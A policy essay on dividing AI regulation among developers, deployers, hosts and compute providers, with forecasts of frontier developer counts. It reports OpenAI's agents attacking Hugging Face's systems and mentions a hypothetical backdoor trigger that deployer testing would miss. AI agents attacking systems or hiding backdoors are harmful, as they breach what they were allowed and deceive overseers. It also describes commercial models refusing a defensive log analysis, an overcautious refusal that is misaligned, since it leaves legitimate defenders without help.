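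Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas. Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the supermarket has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. None of these duties depends on where N is based or how much compute it used.

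However, these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks beforehand. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. AI components of some large EU computer systems have until 31 December 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The main new duties that did start in August 2026 are transparency duties, which require certain providers and deployers to inform users or label artificial content, according to the briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

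The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Deployers previously had to *ensure* that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to *support* that understanding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The same concern is likely to affect other deployer duties, because they apply to thousands of businesses that don't think of themselves as AI companies.

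A more basic objection is that a deployer can't see how a model was trained. The supermarket could run 10,000 old applications through the tool and compare the results by age and sex. But if N had trained the model to favour applications containing a particular phrase, and none of the 10,000 contained it, the test would not reveal this.

Supporters can reply that deployers are customers and can ask for evidence. If large employers refuse to buy a tool without test results, the software firm has to produce them, and it may choose a better-documented model than N's. But N faces less of this pressure, because it gives its weights away and may have no contract with the software firm.

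A new ban in the AI Act shows how lawmakers can divide duties according to what each party controls. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. According to the European Union's explanation of the ban, providers must take reasonable precautions if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images, so a company that uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful advertising does not break it.

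That division spares honest deployers from having to judge safeguards they can't inspect, but the law still depends on the provider to put those safeguards in place. Deployer duties do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, because that person will not keep logs or appoint a supervisor.

### Hosts

Hugging Face hosts more than two million open-weight models. Its terms make users responsible for what they upload, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, a third-party summary. But the company sometimes intervenes, as in 2022, when it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board.

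EU law imposes few duties on a repository that hosts N's weights. The AI Act leaves unchanged the Digital Services Act's liability rules, under which a host is generally not liable for users' illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act. A capable model isn't illegal content merely because someone could misuse it. The AI Act does regulate distributors, but the definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act refers to those who make an AI *system* available. A set of weights is only a model, so a repository that stores weights may fall outside the definition.

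A cloud company that runs the model for paying customers has much more control, because it chooses which models to list and can cut off a customer who misuses one. Microsoft and Amazon began offering the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on their clouds in early 2025, and Microsoft said it had tested the model for safety first. If a legislature made such tests compulsory, a regulator in Washington or Brussels with no power over DeepSeek could still require a cloud company it does regulate to test the model before selling access to it.

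The obvious weakness is that weights can be copied. If 10,000 people download N's model before Hugging Face removes it, any of them can upload it to another site. A well-equipped organisation can also run it privately without much difficulty. Training N's model takes about 64,000 chips for 90 days, but a single server with eight chips may be enough to run a large open-weight model. The places that can run such a model therefore vastly outnumber the few that can train one.

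In reply, supporters point out that most people use whatever is convenient. Suppose 95% of users get N's model from three large clouds. If those clouds block dangerous chemistry questions, they will stop most careless or impulsive misuse. A determined attacker will be among the other 5%. Host duties are therefore more useful against common, moderate harms than against a rare catastrophe that needs only one user.

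Refusing to serve people also has drawbacks, as Hugging Face found after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the evidence with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the request because the logs contained malicious commands. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

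A law that pushed hosts to refuse more requests would lead them to wrongly turn away more defenders, and hosts usually face no penalty for doing so. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring hosts to let verified security teams bypass the filters. A reporting duty would be less intrusive. If large hosts had to disclose attacks by AI agents, as Hugging Face has done, a regulator would learn of some incidents involving developers that no frontier law covers.

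### Compute providers in American proposals

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained the most detailed duties for compute providers. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to follow written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
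- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat these checks before each further use if the customer kept coming back
- record the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when
- keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

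The rules treated American and foreign customers the same. Cluster operators faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. At the prices assumed earlier, renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the fine for a first violation would have been less than 0.04% of the rental bill.

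The bill also had a gap, because it defined a cluster as having a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. N's training run needs about 2.6 × 10^19 useful operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of their maximum, a cluster rated at 6.4 × 10^19 is big enough. The operator of such a cluster would not have had to check N, although N's model was trained with twice the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in President Biden's executive order, which used the same figure for clusters.

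After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California left the customer checks out of SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins list the checks among the features that critics had attacked.

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce published a draft rule that would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training. The rule would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict customers from particular countries (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The Secretary would decide later which models counted as large (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*).

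This rule would have found N, but not L if L is an American company. It would also have required identity checks on all foreign customers, including those renting a small server for a website. According to Heim and colleagues, critics told the government that this would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American clouds. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to customers using compute at frontier scale.

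The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule or formally withdrawn it. The part on AI training lost its original basis when President Trump revoked the executive order it came from.

### What a compute provider can see

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut customers off. Providers already collect much of the data these roles require, because they use it for billing and maintenance. They can estimate the compute available to a customer by multiplying the number of chips rented by the chips' speed and the rental time. Patterns in network traffic and power use help distinguish training from *inference*, the running of a finished model.

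Cloud companies would need to check few customers for frontier training runs. Heim and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The assumptions used here for K and N give 32,000, but nearly all of a cloud company's customers use fewer chips than either figure.

Without looking at a customer's code and data, a compute provider can't tell what the training data contains or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A run that trains a model to translate novels could look much like one that trains a model to find software flaws. Special chip features may eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as having run a test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

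Compute providers' limited knowledge of what their customers are doing is less of a problem for record keeping than for enforcement. A regulator who learns from a provider's records that a developer has rented 64,000 chips for three months can ask the developer what it is training, though the developer has to supply that information. Requiring providers to decide whether to cut off a customer is harder to defend, because the information they have doesn't show whether the customer is doing anything dangerous.

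A developer can also try to hide the size of a training run by splitting it among several compute providers. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were set slightly above current models, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers are large enough.

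This answer works only while the threshold stays close to the frontier. N's run is twice the threshold, so N could stay under it by training for 30 days at each of three companies, using about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP at each. Heim and colleagues therefore also want compute providers to track the rate of use. At N's speed, each company would see a customer on course to pass 10^26 FLOP within 45 days. F needed only 4 × 10^25 FLOP to distil A's model, so it would not have to split its run.

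### Developers that own their chips, and new clouds

The argument assumes that the intermediary is independent of the developer, which is often untrue at the frontier. Heim and colleagues name nine leading operators of very large data centres, and four of them (Alibaba, Google, Meta and Tencent) are also among the eight frontier developers that Bommasani and colleagues listed in 2025. When a company checks its own training runs, the check is no more independent than self-reporting. A cloud company that has invested in a developer has a similar conflict of interest, because it profits from the developer's progress. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases, but these measures require the regulator to supervise the developer as well.

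Three of the nine operators (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent) are Chinese. An American rule on compute providers would have found N because N rented American chips. If N moved to a Chinese cloud, American officials would probably lose track of it. M, the state laboratory, uses government computers, so there is no commercial provider to ask.

Heim and colleagues want governments to agree on common standards, as they have against money laundering, and to make adopting them a condition of access to advanced chips. They concede that countries have a weaker shared interest here, because some may use light rules to attract investment. The scheme also depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in making the chips.

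Concentration among compute providers could fall as well. Economies of scale have favoured large companies so far, but Heim and colleagues note that India, Japan and the UK were already exploring building more of their own computing capacity. They also expect technical changes to test the assumption that frontier training needs very large data centres. If 40 companies could host a large run instead of eight, supervisors would have 132 days for each instead of 660. That is still five times what they could spend on each of 200 developers, so the argument could hold even with many more providers. It would fail if developers could train frontier models on hardware spread among hundreds of small suppliers.

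### Which duties could replace developer rules

Deployer duties can largely replace rules on developers where the harm depends on how an organisation uses a model. Suppose a supermarket uses a model to screen job applicants. Whether the model was trained with 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP does not matter to a rejected applicant. The supermarket can measure whether the tool is fair and stop using it, and an employment regulator can inspect the supermarket. These duties would work equally well with ten developers or a thousand.

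Duties on deployers, hosts and compute providers cannot replace developer rules where the harm occurs before anyone deploys the model, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A compute provider would have seen a large inference workload, which is normal for OpenAI, and the host, Hugging Face, was the victim.

Compute records are best as a complement to the current system, as Heim and colleagues present them, but they could replace its reliance on developers to report themselves. Suppose six companies register in New York, while cloud companies report that those six and three other customers have each used more than 10^26 FLOP for training. DIGIT could then ask the other three about their revenue and models. They might all be exempt from registration, but the office would know they exist.

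Duties on cloud companies that sell access to foreign models would partly make up for a developer's failure to comply, at least for those companies' customers. If a foreign developer ignores EU regulators, a cloud company that offers its model could still test it, publish the results and report incidents. A repository can do less, because it can't monitor how a model is used after download. No host or compute provider is involved when someone runs the weights on a private server.

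## The case for preparing for wide access to capable models

Several authors conclude that rules on developers can only postpone wide access to dangerous capabilities, and that governments should use the time to make society harder to harm. On this view, a list of frontier developers is useful as long as it gives defenders time, even if it later becomes badly incomplete.

### Why leaders usually meet a danger first

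*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017. By 2021 it cost $5, because each dollar bought more computation and better algorithms needed less of it. Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so the same investment produces better performance.

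As a given level of AI performance gets cheaper, more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). The biggest spenders also move further ahead, because their budgets buy more performance (the *performance effect*).

The paper cites chips whose performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and image-recognition algorithms whose compute requirements halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Suppose a leader spends $140 million on the first model that can perform some dangerous task. A company with $10 million could match that model after a little over two years, and a research group with $100,000 after almost six. By the time the company matches it, the leader's $140 million buys performance that would have cost nearly $2 billion at the start. At Ball's faster rate, a tenfold fall each year, the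 company would need about 14 months.

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to stay ahead by even more than this, because leaders keep raising their budgets and no longer publish their best methods. But a leader's advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful for the task. Followers also don't have to train their own model if the leader publishes its weights or a thief steals them.

Leading developers are not always the first to build a dangerous model. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A specialised model trained with that much compute could help someone design a biological weapon, and its developer would be nowhere near the frontier. A leading developer can also have a dangerous model without knowing it.

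### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, responds to a proposal to keep models that terrorists could misuse out of their hands indefinitely. She calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the leaders' models an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

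Toner's argument depends on what a policy is meant to do. A government can follow progress at the frontier by watching the largest computing clusters. But to stop novices from hacking the power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which becomes cheaper to reach every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

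She would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying their general availability for a limited time. If followers normally needed nine months to catch up, forecasting an ability three months before the leader's model appeared and delaying open releases by six months would double the buffer to 18 months.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to plan how to use that time. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Most AI policy acts on the first two stages. Adaptation, as they use the term, acts on the last three and takes the model's spread as given.

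Governments could discourage attacks on a power grid by prosecuting attackers across borders. Grid operators could use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so that fewer attacks succeed. Hospitals could install backup power, and cities could rehearse restarting the grid. None of these measures depends on who trained the attacker's model or whether a regulator had heard of the developer.

Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on developers, much as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions. They list registering large training runs as one way to learn where new abilities will appear, and they recommend releasing models in stages.

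### Resilience as an alternative to control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should reject non-proliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They want policymakers to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm.

One argument for preparing for wide access is that misuse often can't be detected from a request to a model. A marketing department and a thief after passwords might both ask for the same persuasive email. Email filters and browser warnings work whoever asked for it, and engineers have spent decades improving them against human attackers. The other argument is that safety is fragile if it depends on a few companies keeping control, because one leak of weights or one cheaper training method can undo it. And if thousands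 of products run on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them.

After the release of several more capable models, the two authors returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that non-proliferation can delay the spread of capable models by a few months at most. They accept that short restrictions might help defenders, but warn that a government trying to maintain them for longer would have to control open-weight models, then commercial access, and perhaps eventually what researchers publish.

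The disagreement is sharpest over open-weight models. Pilz and colleagues warn developers against publishing the weights of advanced models because publication is irreversible. Toner values the present delay before open equivalents appear. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote open releases, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no single company becomes indispensable. This choice directly affects the buffer, since an open release equips both a small hospital's security team and the people attacking it.

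Advocates of preparing for wide access also disagree about AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a catastrophe speculative and expect the same downstream defences to help. Bernardi and colleagues suggest audits and mandatory human oversight of important decisions. Toner says that her argument doesn't cover this risk. One possible reason is that harm can occur as soon as the leading developer has the capability, as it did when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

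### Patching software before followers can find the flaws

Anthropic has been running something close to a trial of the buffer since April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, but withheld it from the public. By 22 May these organisations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The table shows what happened to the flaws that Anthropic or the model rated as serious in those projects.

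| What has to happen | Who must do it | Progress by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible flaws | Anthropic, using the model | 6,202 found |
| Check that they are real and serious | Mostly outside security firms | 1,752 checked, 1,094 confirmed as serious |
| Tell the maintainers | Anthropic | About 530 reported, some of them unchecked at the maintainers' request |
| Write and release a fix | The maintainers | 75 fixed |
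| Install the fix | Everyone who runs the software | No count |

The model did the first step quickly, but people had to do most of the rest. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. At that rate, a project with 40 such flaws, whose maintainers can work on four at a time, would need 20 weeks to fix them all. If followers catch up in six months, users would have about six weeks left to install the last fixes.

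The early numbers were bound to be low because Anthropic had only just begun reporting, but the later ones are more troubling. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public record on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. That was 15 more than the 202 Garrity (2026) had counted in early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is an unfriendly judge, and its own research suggests that the record is incomplete, since it traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed.

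Companies repairing their own code seem to have done better. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches have been released so far, including those for Anthropic's open-source findings. One patch can fix several flaws, so the two figures don't give a reliable repair rate. They also come from only 33 organisations, and outsiders can't check them. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

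The money went mainly to finding vulnerabilities, which was already fast. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models and $4 million in donations to organisations that support open-source maintainers. Since October, a free scanning service from Anthropic has also sent findings straight to maintainers, who must then check them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

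Maintainers will also have less time to fix flaws before they become public. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because other models increasingly find the same ones (Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026)). A maintainer who needs 60 days will then finish a month after publication instead of a month before it. Anthropic will agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocols, where short deadlines are most dangerous because repairs are slow and a successful attack could do great damage.

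Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years been better than unaided humans at finding flaws. Attackers could also use them freely, yet they became standard defensive tools. VulnCheck reports that attackers had exploited only two of Anthropic's 442 published flaws, but that is weak evidence about the thousands still unpublished, which attackers may not have found yet. The history of fuzzers suggests that defenders will eventually benefit from better tools, but a hospital with no security staff could still be at greater risk for a few years first.

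### When defence takes longer than the lag

Software is a favourable case because a maintainer can fix a flaw permanently and copy the fix to millions of machines. Biology may not allow a similar fix. Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. If followers need six months to acquire the ability to design such a toxin, and a treatment takes two years to develop, test and distribute, the public is exposed for 18 months. New dangers may arrive during that time. Toner admits that if several came at once, she would be pessimistic about society's chances.

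The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Governments also have political reasons to neglect this work. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own.

Defenders of adaptation answer that a cure is only one kind of defence. An attacker with a recipe still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track dangerous materials and stockpile protective equipment before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. These measures would also help against attackers who never used AI. But incomplete coverage is a problem here too, because if 45 of 50 DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker will look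 for one of the other five. Still, a supplier has premises and ships physical goods, so inspectors can find it more easily than someone running a downloaded model.

The answer is persuasive where a physical bottleneck exists, but much less so where one person could cause mass casualties with ordinary materials. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of abilities that heavily favour attackers, but doubt that even global coordination could contain them completely. Toner replies that indefinite control would also fail, and would become more intrusive each year. These points can both be true. If they are, temporary restrictions are most valuable where defences take longest to develop.

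Adaptation therefore still depends on rules for developers, but how many developers the rules must cover depends on what the rules are for. To get a warning, a regulator needs to cover whichever developer reaches the ability first, and that developer has to notice and report it. In the earlier example, regulating A, B and C would be enough if A got there first. To keep the ability from spreading, the regulator must cover every developer that could match it. If F distils A's model and publishes the weights, the buffer ends that day, even if A, B and C have followed every rule.

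## Is the number of frontier developers growing?

A regulator that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading needs to know how many developers could match the leaders. Forecasts of rapid growth usually count models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and that count can rise even if no new developers enter the field.

The ten invented developers from the first section show why. A, B and C have each trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A has the largest run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and five developers, A to E, have a model within a factor of ten of it. Suppose each of the ten then trains a new model with five times as much compute as its last, which is about a year's growth for frontier language models according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Seven would have passed 10^26 FLOP, up from three, but the same five would be within a factor of ten of the largest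 run, and there would still be ten developers.

It helps to distinguish three numbers: models above an absolute threshold, models near the largest training run, and the developers behind either group. Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 cover models, but neither forecasts the number of developers.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

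| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The columns for absolute thresholds are running totals, so a model from 2023 that nobody uses any more still counts in 2028. The last column counts only each year's new models. This difference explains some of the contrast, but the number of new models per year above 10^26 FLOP also grows, from about seven in 2025 to 34 in 2028. The last column stays flat because its cut-off rises with the largest training run.

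Kumar and Manning start from the computing power used for all AI work, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their central case. That figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a weighting they call subjective. They then assume that training released models takes 40% of this computing power in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

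Kumar and Manning then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total. In each size range, a program draws models at random until it has used up that range's compute. They ran the program 1,000 times to get their intervals.

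To do this they need the size of the largest model, so they introduce the "largest model share", the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run. Suppose developers together use 4 × 10^27 FLOP in one year to train the models they release. With a share of 50%, the largest run is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and at most two developers can train at that scale. With a share of 5%, the largest run is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and up to twenty can. A large number of frontier developers may therefore mean that newcomers have caught up, or that no developer has trained a much larger model than the rest.

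Kumar and Manning expected more developers to join the top group, so they made low shares more likely in their forecast. The middle of their distribution is about 16%, which allows for six developers at the largest scale. Because they assumed that the group would grow, their results aren't evidence that it has.

The historical shares don't show whether the number of frontier developers is growing either, because they follow no clear trend. The largest model took 46% of the year's compute in 2020, 15% in 2022, about 37% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. At those shares, at most two, six, two and ten developers could have trained a model that large. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run also rose and then fell, from seven in 2020 to 19, 16 and 11 in the following years.

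Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023 and found that every observed count fell inside their intervals. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, which made the test easier to pass. They also warn that the totals are not counts of regulated models. For instance, a model offered only in China falls outside EU law, while a company that modifies someone else's model may fall under it.

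### Epoch's three scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead of the total. Epoch estimates that run's compute by multiplying the cost of the hardware by the computing speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then distributes the other models below that level in the pattern they have followed since 2010. Its three scenarios differ in how much the leader invests, how many notable models appear each year and how many of those come near the largest run in compute.

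| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch's forecast of 30 models at the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 at the end of 2026. Both use Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

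The forecasts agree less about the number of models near the largest run, which matter more to a regulator trying to follow the frontier. In Epoch's median case, the number of these models grows 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030, which implies about seven in 2026. Kumar and Manning's median for 2026 is 15. Seven is still within their interval of six to 29, so the disagreement mostly reflects how little the past data constrain the forecasts. Epoch calls the historical trend weak.

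The conservative scenario assumes that investment in the largest clusters levels off and that only one or two developers keep paying for them. These assumptions may conflict. If the leaders stopped building larger clusters, the maximum size would stay fixed, and a follower would have several years to reach a tenth of it. A slowdown among the leaders could well increase the number of developers near the largest run.

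Epoch AI calculated that training all the models in the aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while projections for all the world's AI data centres cluster around 100. Dozens of developers could be close to the leader in 2030 only if the leader's training run were much smaller than in that scenario, or if the world built power stations far faster than most forecasters expect.

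### The latest counts

The most recent itemised list, from Epoch AI, covers models up to the middle of 2025 and has 33 that Epoch thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP. That closely matches Kumar and Manning's median, which rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not confidently rule them out.

Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning expected seven by the end of the year, so this is a slow start, though two models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

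No comparable list exists for 2026. In April, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 32 new models above the threshold in 2026. The report fits that forecast, but "tens" would also fit many others.

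The forecasts are hard to check because the leading developers have stopped publishing the necessary details. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the usual growth rate, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers' spending on compute has kept rising steeply, so it is more likely that larger runs have gone unreported than that growth has stopped.

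When a developer publishes nothing about how it trained a model, Epoch AI often estimates the training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as o1. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no compute figure.

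Errors of this size matter most when a model is close to a legal threshold. Epoch AI's list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold that California and New York use. Epoch has concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found ways to get more out of the later stages of training. If the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, then GPT-5, the most prominent model of August 2025, was below the threshold. A count of models that used nearly as much compute as the largest training run can also miss a leading model that used less.

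The amount of compute the developers have suggests that the true number above 10^26 FLOP is well over two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
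| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

At the chip speed assumed earlier for K, SpaceXAI could do 10^26 FLOP in under five days using all its chips. OpenAI could match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days using a tenth of its own chips. Much of this capacity serves customers or runs experiments, so it isn't proof that any particular model exceeded the threshold. Still, 10^26 FLOP is no longer a large commitment of compute for any of the five.

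The published counts are probably too low because some models are undisclosed. The counts will also miss more models as time passes, because Epoch's database covers notable models, and models far behind the leaders are less likely to be notable. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and considered fewer than half of them notable. The counts will omit models above 10^26 FLOP in the same way once that much compute is ordinary.

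### From models to developers

The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, which is 19 in total. If the average of just under three models per developer held, the 165 models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028 would come from about 60 developers. It is also quite possible that the same 12 developers would make them all, since each would need about 14 models and OpenAI released its eight in little more than two years. The forecast is therefore compatible with 12 developers or with 60. A regulator with 24 supervisors would have two for each developer if there were 12, but fewer than one for every two developers if there were 60.

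The forecast of 14 to 16 models a year close in compute to the largest training run supports a narrower guess. If each developer releases two such models a year, there would be seven or eight developers. That is close to the eight that Bommasani and colleagues named in March 2025, although they did not choose them by compute. The number would be lower still if some developers release several sizes of a model, or separate models for text and video.

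The 12 developers on the compute list include only five of the eight, leaving out Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. The other seven are Huawei, Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance, Zhipu, Inflection and the oil company Saudi Aramco, whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A company like Aramco can cross a compute threshold without coming near the frontier in capability.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of frontier model usage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Four equal companies would score 2,500 and a monopoly 10,000. About a dozen providers share the market for frontier models, which scores about 1,150, roughly the same as nine equal companies would. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. By this measure, frontier AI is already less concentrated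 than the phrase "a handful of companies" suggests, though a provider with many users has not necessarily trained a model close in scale to the largest training run.

### Companies that have entered

Some recent entrants come from other industries. The phone maker Xiaomi and the social network Xiaohongshu both began publishing open-weight language models in 2025. Neither is among the 12 developers on Epoch's list, but the list is too old to show what they have trained since. Both companies already had engineers and customers, and income from their existing businesses can pay for models that don't yet earn anything.

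Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, was not among Bommasani and colleagues' eight either. In July 2026 it presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, or *parameters*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe it as an open-weight model close enough to the leading closed ones to matter for cyber security, though British and American government testers still found a clear gap. Training compute depends on how much data the model processed as well as on its parameter count, so a regulator would have to ask Moonshot whether K3 crossed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

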